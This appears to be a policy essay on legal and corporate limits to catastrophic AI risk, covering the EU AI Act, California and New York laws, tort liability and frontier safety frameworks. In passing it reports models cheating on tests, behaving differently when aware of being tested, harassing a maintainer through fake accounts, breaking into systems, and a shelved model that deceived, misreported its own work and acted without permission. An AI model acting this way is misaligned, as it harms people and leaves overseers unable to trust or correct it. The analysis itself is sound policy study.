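Tests can overstate the danger too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent of runs its reasoning described the results it was seeing as fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had believed real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models mistake real use for a simulation. Cheating can also make a model seem more capable than it is, and AISI found cheating in all its tests of cyber abilities.

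### Waiting for evidence or acting without it

One response to this uncertainty is to wait for better evidence before regulating. Supporters can point out that a forecast based on opinion does little to help a regulator choose a precaution. A rule that targets the wrong danger costs money and may delay useful products without making anyone safer. It may also be hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around it. Justice Stevens raised a similar objection to OSHA's policy on carcinogens.

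The other response is to allow for ignorance. Regulators can add a margin of safety, as the EPA did in the discharge limits that the court upheld in the Hercules case, or make developers prove that their systems are safe, as *Affirmative safety* proposes. Supporters of this response can answer that there might be no conclusive evidence of an irreversible catastrophe until it happens. Developers also control much of the evidence, and they have less reason to look for dangers if a lack of proof excuses them from regulation.

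Being unsure of a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. Suppose a regulator thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent. The average is about 5 percent, so the regulator should take the risk almost as seriously as if it knew the chance was 5 percent.

Waiting makes more sense for harms that appear gradually and can be repaired. If AI makes online fraud more common, regulators can count the losses each year and tighten the rules. Waiting makes much less sense for loss of control, which might be irreversible. But moving the burden of proof to developers can amount to a ban if the required proof is impossible. A developer could hardly run three million realistic tests of whether its model would seize power, so a regulator who wants approval to remain possible must say what other evidence would be enough.

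Waiting for evidence is also hard to defend if nobody has to collect it. Requiring developers to report incidents and give outside testers access to their models would cost far less than delaying a model, and people on both sides of the debate have reason to support it. The testers need access to more than a model's answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research showing that tests limited to answers detect fewer risks.

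### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

For cyberattacks, researchers could publish predictions from their risk models and compare them with the number of attacks and the losses in later years. If the predictions were consistently ten times too high, the case for strict rules would be weaker. If they were about right, cost-benefit analysis would become much more useful. For biological weapons, larger uplift studies using harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms could show whether novices can complete the difficult practical steps with a model's help.

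Testers could also repeat the same test with increasing amounts of computing power and report whether the results had levelled off. Developers could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of real use to find out how much its awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Any search of records has to be thorough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. That search had missed some records, which contained a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar or worse severity.

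Regulators would also benefit from knowing how much each safeguard reduces dangerous behaviour under realistic attack. Under the feasibility standard, they could then avoid requiring safeguards that do nothing, and a cost-benefit analyst could compare the others by price. These measurements could show whether safeguards keep working as models improve, which is one of the main things people disagree about when they estimate the probability of losing control of a system far more capable than today's. None of them would measure that probability directly.

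## What the law requires of AI developers

No statute in the European Union or the United States sets a numerical limit on the catastrophic risk an AI model may pose. Legislators have instead used words such as "acceptable", "reasonable" and "feasible", or have let developers set their own limits. The table groups the main rules by the standard each most resembles.

| Rule | Operative words | Closest standard | When it applies |
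|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" until what remains is "judged to be acceptable" | Feasibility, plus an undefined safe level | From December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice (most advanced general-purpose models) | Developers "will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | A safe level that the developer chooses | Now, but voluntary |
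| California's SB 1047 | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Reasonable care | Never (vetoed in 2024) |
| California's SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | None | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a safety framework | None | From January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (unfair practices) | Harm to consumers "not outweighed by countervailing benefits" | Cost-justified | Now |
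| Negligence law | "Reasonable care" | Often cost-justified | Now, after harm occurs |

### How Article 9 changed

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers, assist the police or control critical infrastructure. Developers must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use.

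The European Commission proposed the first version in 2021, and Parliament adopted amendments to it in June 2023. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, shows the two side by side. The Commission's *Article 9* gives the final text as it stood in July 2026.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce risks through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
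| Test for residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Weighing precautions against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Required during testing | Not mentioned |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved "when relevant" | Not mentioned |
| Explaining the judgement to customers | Disclose residual risks | Disclose them with "the reasoned judgements made" | Not mentioned |

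Parliament therefore won the argument over "as far as possible" but lost most of the language about reasonableness. The Council, which represents the member states, limited Article 9 to risks that developers can "reasonably" reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. The final text also calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino supported Parliament's version before the negotiations. They had seen the trouble that "as far as possible" caused for medical devices, and they wanted developers to weigh costs and benefits openly. The systems that could do the most good, such as those that decide which patients need urgent care, may also be among the riskiest, and needless expense could keep them out of use. But a system should stay off the market if its risks still outweigh its benefits after the developer has taken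 every feasible precaution.

They also warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if regulators read it together with the other amendments about reasonableness, most of which have since been dropped. American regulators consider both whether engineers can build a precaution and whether the industry can afford it, but Article 9 mentions only technical feasibility. Taken literally, it could require a precaution that would bankrupt the developer.

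Regulators will probably avoid that result by relying on the words "reasonably" and "appropriate balance". *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* uses proportionality and the British ALARP rule to interpret acceptable residual risk under the Act. This is a sensible way to make the text workable, but British inspectors can also use published upper limits on risk and rules of thumb for gross disproportion, and Article 9 contains neither.

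Article 9 also does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Under the Commission's proposal, most developers would have certified their own systems against technical standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that the bodies that write such standards consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Developers might instead copy the large technology companies, whose practices can get worse. In early 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted because it feared losing ground to OpenAI.

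Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a compromise between the drafts, but the negotiators did not adopt it. Risk managers already understand ALARP, and its disproportion factor can rise with the danger, which suits a technology with a small chance of doing very serious harm.

### When the duties begin

Developers do not have to comply with Article 9 yet, because an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its duties. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if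 the standards are still missing.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release a recruitment system in November 2027 and avoid rules that would apply to a rival's identical system released a month later.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. A general image generator falls under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, adequate safeguards reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent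 the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A developer who fails this reasonableness standard may not sell the system.

### Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice

The most serious risks discussed so far, such as biological weapons and loss of control, come mainly from general-purpose models, which the AI Act regulates separately. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but does not specify how far they must reduce these risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

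A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives developers one way to comply. The procedure in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* works roughly as follows:

1. The developer lists the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
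2. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the present model's abilities. The developer explains why using these tiers will keep the risk acceptable.
3. It tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that users manage to defeat.
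4. Under Commitment 4, it "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. Before release, it sends the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

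Suppose a developer's criterion is that any model able to give a novice substantial help with making a known pathogen must have certain safeguards in place. Its new model falls just short of that ability in tests, but the testers had only a week. To maintain the safety margin, the developer should treat the model as if it had the ability.

Commitment 4 resembles a safe-level standard, because it makes no exception for developers that find the necessary safeguards too expensive. But the developer decides what "acceptable" means. Two companies could adopt different criteria for the same danger, and a company could let cost influence its criteria. The estimates don't have to be numerical. A developer may describe a risk as "moderate", or a harm as unlikely but high-impact, and such descriptions would be hard to compare with a limit of one in a million.

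The developer also does not have to choose its criteria far in advance. It must approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model. It can revise the framework later if it records how and why. Two weeks before a launch, a company has usually spent most of the money and may know the test results, so it has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. A much earlier deadline would make the commitment stronger.

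The Code improves on Article 9 in some ways. A developer must put its reasons in writing and give the regulator an unredacted copy of its framework. The Code also defines the "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so copying the rest of the industry is not enough where that term applies.

### Enforcing the European rules

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that creates no new duties. A developer that does not sign it must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15m.

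The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

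The AI Office could use these requests to find out whether developers' criteria are serious. But there is no official limit to compare a criterion with, so officials who wanted to challenge one would have to argue without it that the criterion is inappropriate. The office also needs enough experts. When the Code appeared in 2025, the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended increasing the office's safety unit to 100 staff. They expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

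### California's vetoed limit

California came close to enacting a limit on risk in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100m to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations in training. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500m of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

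The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, to be able to shut a model down, and to write a safety protocol before training began. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators weakened this to "reasonable care" in August 2024.

American courts usually decide whether a risk is "unreasonable" much as they decide whether somebody was negligent, so SB 1047 would have applied that test when a model was released rather than after it caused harm. "Unreasonable" leaves the same uncertainty as "acceptable" does in Europe. One judge might find a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths unreasonable and another might find it tolerable, especially if the model could also help cure diseases.

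Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He was partly right, because smaller models can become dangerous as training methods improve. That is a reason to cover more models, but it does not show that developers should be free to release a large model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

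### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a different law, SB 53, a year later. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

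SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, but it goes a little beyond disclosure. A developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promises not to release a model until outside experts have tested it, California's attorney general can penalise it for breaking the promise. But a company that makes only vague promises commits itself to little, and any company can change its promises as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

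The penalties are also small, at no more than $1m per violation. Anthropic earned that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and replaced most of the text with requirements based on SB 53. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office to oversee them, and allows penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

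So neither state limits the risk itself. Supporters can argue that officials do not yet know enough to set a limit and will learn from published frameworks and incident reports. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it would be more convincing if the laws also provided for a limit once the evidence was available.

### Federal law

As of early December 2026, Congress has not set a limit on catastrophic AI risk either. The strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is still a bill.

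The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about safety. It can also act against "unfair" practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". Congress designed this cost-benefit test to protect consumers from ordinary commercial harms, and it would be an awkward way to decide whether a model poses too great a risk to everyone.

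President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a national framework to replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though Congress could override one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. If Congress did override the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer even have to publish their safety policies.

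### How a court would judge negligence

Where legislators have set no limit, victims can still sue. American negligence law generally requires a victim to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injury. European courts consider similar questions. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the factors that commonly matter are the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions, and how much those precautions would reduce the activity's usefulness.

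Suppose a developer could have spent $5m on a filter that would have lowered the chance of a $20bn cyberattack by 1 in 1,000. The filter would have reduced the expected loss by $20m, so under Learned Hand's formula the developer was negligent to leave it out. If the filter would have lowered the chance by only 1 in 10,000, it would have reduced the expected loss by $2m, and leaving it out was reasonable.

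Uncertainty about such small changes in probability usually helps the developer, because the victim has to prove the case. Under the British rule from Edwards, that uncertainty would count against the developer.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Ramakrishnan defended negligence as the best general basis for holding AI developers liable, but proposed two changes. The first is that courts should sometimes compensate people for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. The second is that a jury should be able to hear a case even if the victim cannot identify the developer's mistake, provided the model did something resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect. The second change would help someone harassed by a model through fake accounts,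 as Mythos 5 did to a software maintainer in AISI's test, because outsiders can seldom tell which training decision led to such behaviour.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. A model might bring the public $1bn of benefits and earn its developer $100m, but cause $300m of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful, the developer would lose $200m by releasing the model, so it would not release it. Under negligence, it would release the model, and society would have a net gain of at least $700m.

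The victims would then bear the $300m, the kind of trade-off that critics of aggregation reject. A government could avoid this by keeping strict liability and subsidising the most useful models, but it would have to identify them.

### Why liability can discourage safety research

Ramakrishnan also argues that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. Society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the dangers of their own models, because developers have the closest access to them. But a developer that investigates a danger may create evidence for a future lawsuit. If its researchers report in March that a model can help people attack hospitals, and somebody uses it for such an attack in June, the victims can use the report to help prove that the company could have foreseen the attack. A developer that never ran the test could more easily claim that nobody knew of the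 danger.

Courts can also find a company negligent for failing to investigate. This would work for standard tests that every competent developer runs. It is less likely to work for new dangers, which are the ones society most needs developers to look for, because a victim would have to show that a reasonable company would have thought of a test that nobody had yet invented.

Ramakrishnan concludes that no change in liability rules can adequately solve the problem. Government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks. SB 53 gives them little such power, because developers mostly choose what to investigate. The European Code goes further by requiring tests for particular risks and some access for independent evaluators.

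### Weil's proposal to price in catastrophe

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has more confidence in liability, and argues in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for strict liability for advanced AI. He thinks negligence law is too lenient on developers, because a victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution, cause great harm and owe nothing. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, which remain dangerous even when people are careful.

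Strict liability still cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets and insurance. Weil would therefore have courts award punitive damages for smaller incidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. Courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition. The calculation could work like this:

1. Releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10m for each life, the loss would be $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $100m.
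2. No developer or insurer could pay $10 trillion, so without a further rule the company has little financial reason to consider this risk.
3. The same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller incident that the company could pay for.
4. If a court adds $1bn in punitive damages to the bill for the smaller incident, the company expects to pay $100m (0.1 × $1bn), the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

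Weil's proposal is an ingenious way to make a company consider a disaster for which nobody could collect damages. It gives the developer a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions, so a regulator does not have to choose them. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the developers' safety.

The method depends on a smaller incident happening first. An AI system that behaved well until it could seize control would cause no such incident. The damages also become too large to pay as the possible loss grows. If the 1 in 100,000 risk were of human extinction, a loss of $80,000 trillion at the same value per life, the punitive damages for the smaller incident would have to be $8 trillion.

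American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller incident did $20m of damage, Weil's method would require an award of 50 times that amount.

Weil's proposal could also worsen the problem that Ramakrishnan identifies. The award depends on an estimate of the catastrophic risk, and much of the evidence for that estimate would come from the developer's own files. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 in a company memo, instead of 1 in 100,000, would raise the punitive damages from $1bn to $10bn. Under ordinary strict liability, a company gains less by remaining ignorant because it must pay for the harm whether or not it could have foreseen it. The proposal would work much better if the law also required independent testing, so that developers could not reduce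 the damages they owe by avoiding evidence of the risk.

### What compensation cannot repair

Keating objects to relying on liability because money cannot repair some harms. In his article on irreparable injury, he argues that preventing these harms matters more than preventing those that money can repair, and that this justifies more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would require. The law then has to set limits before anyone is hurt, as it does for pesticides and cotton dust.

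In many American states, damages for wrongful death depend largely on the income and support survivors have lost, and include nothing for the value of life to the person who died. A company that kills a retired person with no dependants may owe very little. Higher damages would give companies a stronger reason to be careful, but would not compensate the person who died.

Weil can fairly reply that tort law does more than compensate victims, because the prospect of paying damages also changes what a developer does beforehand. But under liability, a developer may run any risk for which it is willing to pay. The chemical plant's owners, for example, would rather pay for four deaths a year than install control B. A regulator applying Keating's standards would require them to reduce the risk further, even if they were willing to pay.

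A developer that caused a catastrophe might not even pay for the damage. Bankruptcy would protect it from most of the bill for a million deaths, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. The threat of a lawsuit can still make developers more careful about harms they could afford to pay for, such as fraud or a limited cyberattack. Preventing larger harms would require someone with the power to stop a model's release. The European Commission now has that power over general-purpose models, but it has not published the level of risk at which it would use it.

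## How AI companies set limits on risk

No regulator has published a limit on catastrophic AI risk, so the leading AI companies set their own in policies usually called frontier safety frameworks. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. They differ in how much risk a company will accept once its safeguards are in place.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model with a "high" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model at the "critical" level needs them during development too. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

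The word "minimize" suggests a feasibility standard, under which OpenAI would keep adding safeguards for as long as it could. But "sufficiently" lets OpenAI stop earlier, once it decides that the risk is low enough, so the wording is closer to a safe-level standard that doesn't specify the level.

Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level" only after an internal body judges the safety case adequate. This framework, too, sets no maximum probability of harm for an adequate case.

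### Anthropic's promise of an acceptable level

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". One capability threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with only an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and strengthen defences against misuse and theft.

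This was a safe-level standard in form, but Anthropic also wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits" when choosing the safeguards and believed they were achievable with enough investment. A company does not show that its safeguards make a model safe by choosing ones it expects to be able to afford.

The arrangement worked while the safeguards were affordable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protection, which included software that blocks requests for help with weapons. It later reported that the cost had been reasonable.

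### What changed in version 3

When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

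Anthropic also pointed out that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that more capable models would need. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Under a true safe-level standard, a company that could not build the necessary safeguards would have to stop. Anthropic instead changed its promise, giving up the limit before it could force the company to halt. It did reject an easier option, which was to keep the old promise but define the future safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them.

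Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that using or stealing its models won't make anyone, including teams backed by the most powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such AI includes ambitious security research, central records of all its critical development work, and an outside review of its risk reports. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

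The table compares the wording of these policies.

| Policy | Condition for going ahead | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safe level that the company chooses |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An internal body finds the safety case adequate | A safe level that the company chooses |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Risks stay "below acceptable levels" | A safe level that the company chooses |
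| Anthropic, version 3.4, for the industry | A strong argument that catastrophe is not significantly more likely | Safe level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, for itself | It carries out the safeguards it expects to achieve, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | Feasibility, then a comparison of costs and benefits |

Anthropic makes that comparison in a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a senior safety officer must approve the report. The comparison sets a model's total benefits against its total risks, so Anthropic does not have to show that it has taken every precaution worth its cost, as the cost-justified standard would require. The chemical plant would pass such a test without any controls, because its profits exceed the monetary value placed on the deaths it causes, but a cost-benefit analyst would still require control A.

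Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, or delay until it can do so. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a rival that has such a model but can't make that argument, and a close race is likely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei, the chief executive, as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to.

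### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the risk competitors' models already pose. A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and version 3 gave marginal risk a larger role. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows something similar, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

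An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Ten companies each offer a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. In any year there is a 1 percent chance that a terrorist group tries to get this help, and it would succeed in an attack if it did. The group tries each model in turn, and each company's safeguards have an even chance of stopping it. With n models available, the yearly chance of an attack is

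1% × (1 − 0.5^n)

| Models available | Yearly chance of an attack | Percentage points added by the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.97% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.999% | 0.001 |

Suppose everyone agrees that a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is acceptable, and ten companies each assess how much risk their own model adds to the risk from the other nine. Each finds that its model adds only about 1 in 100,000, so all ten go ahead. The total risk from the ten models is about 1 in 100, a hundred times the acceptable level. The companies' figures add up to only about 1 in 10,000, so even their sum does not reveal the problem. The assessments miss about 99 percent of the risk because each company leaves out any attack that another company's model could have made possible.

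Loss of control is different because each company's system adds its own risk. If each of ten systems had its own 0.1 percent chance of escaping control, the total risk would again be about 1 percent, but each company would be responsible for about a tenth of it and could not call its share negligible. Marginal risk is therefore a much weaker excuse for systems that might escape control than for systems that criminals might misuse.

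### Whether a rival's recklessness is an excuse

In the example, a company that withdrew its model would lower the chance of an attack from 0.999 percent to 0.998 percent. It would lose its revenue and make the public hardly any safer. Anthropic argues that the public could even be worse off if a careful developer paused alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. For a single company deciding what to do, this is a serious argument, since a precaution is worth only the harm it prevents, as a cost-benefit analyst would have to accept.

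But people are not usually excused for causing harm because somebody else would have caused it anyway. In Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway, a Wisconsin case of 1927, two fires joined and destroyed a man's timber. Sparks from a locomotive had started one, and the court inferred that some unknown person had started the other. Either fire alone would have destroyed the timber. The court made the railway pay for all the damage, though it suggested it might have decided differently if the other fire had started naturally.

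That exception matters here because Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Unlike the risks of natural disasters, those of rival companies' models are unavoidable only from the point of view of the company making the argument, and each of the ten companies in the example could make the same argument about the other nine. The argument is strongest for a model that anyone can already download, because nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker for a model that runs on a rival's own computers, and weakest for one that a rival is only expected to release.

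Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company acting alone can influence others. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals become interested in a safety practice once job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. If so, a company that holds back may reduce the total risk by more than its own share. But rivals will probably copy a practice that costs little much sooner than a decision to give up sales.

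Version 3.4 includes some protection against abuse of the argument. If the argument is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make the reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't lower the total risk.

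### Binding a whole industry at once

OSHA avoids the problem by setting one limit for every employer in an industry. In the example of the ten companies, suppose better safeguards would let a terrorist group through only once in 1,000 attempts, instead of once in two. Installing them at one company would lower the yearly chance of an attack from 0.999 to 0.998 percent, while installing them at all ten would lower it to just under the acceptable level of 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000.

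A common rule may also make precautions feasible for an industry when one company could not afford them alone. A mill that paid for ventilation on its own might lose customers to a dustier and cheaper one, but when every mill has to pay, they can all raise their prices. Many of the measures that Anthropic recommends but will not promise to take alone could be precautions of this kind.

The case for a common rule is stronger for AI misuse than it was for cotton dust, because a mill owner who reduced dust alone still protected the mill's own workers, while an AI company that acts alone against misuse may protect hardly anyone.

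Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In his essay, Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also wants to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

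The AI Futures Project supports giving governments the power to block models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature, but still thinks giving governments this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public.

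An American rule would not bind AI developers abroad, just as OSHA's rules do not bind employers abroad. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It would therefore probably require an international agreement. Who is right depends largely on how long researchers will take to learn to control superintelligent systems.

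### How the frameworks score

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in safety-critical industries. It used 65 criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent.

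Defining a risk tolerance was one of the companies' weakest areas. Almost none set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, and most did not specify a capability level at which they would pause development.

The scores measure what companies have written, and a company with a vague policy could still be careful in practice. The criteria also reward numerical limits, and Koessler and colleagues doubt that estimates of AI risk are good enough yet for such limits to decide a release on their own. But unless a company states how much risk it will tolerate, in numbers or in words, outsiders cannot tell whether it has exceeded that level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which is newer than the study, does not contain a numerical limit either.

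### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows people's intentions. She said it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

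OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, using its own tests and standard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That sounds like a safe level, but Jain also described safety as involving a "trade-off". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. The company was therefore weighing usefulness against risk in setting the bar.

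The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes cancel a planned launch for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do about a catastrophic risk, because the model's faults, such as misreporting its own work, would also have annoyed customers. OpenAI would face a harder choice if a model worked well for its customers but endangered everyone else.

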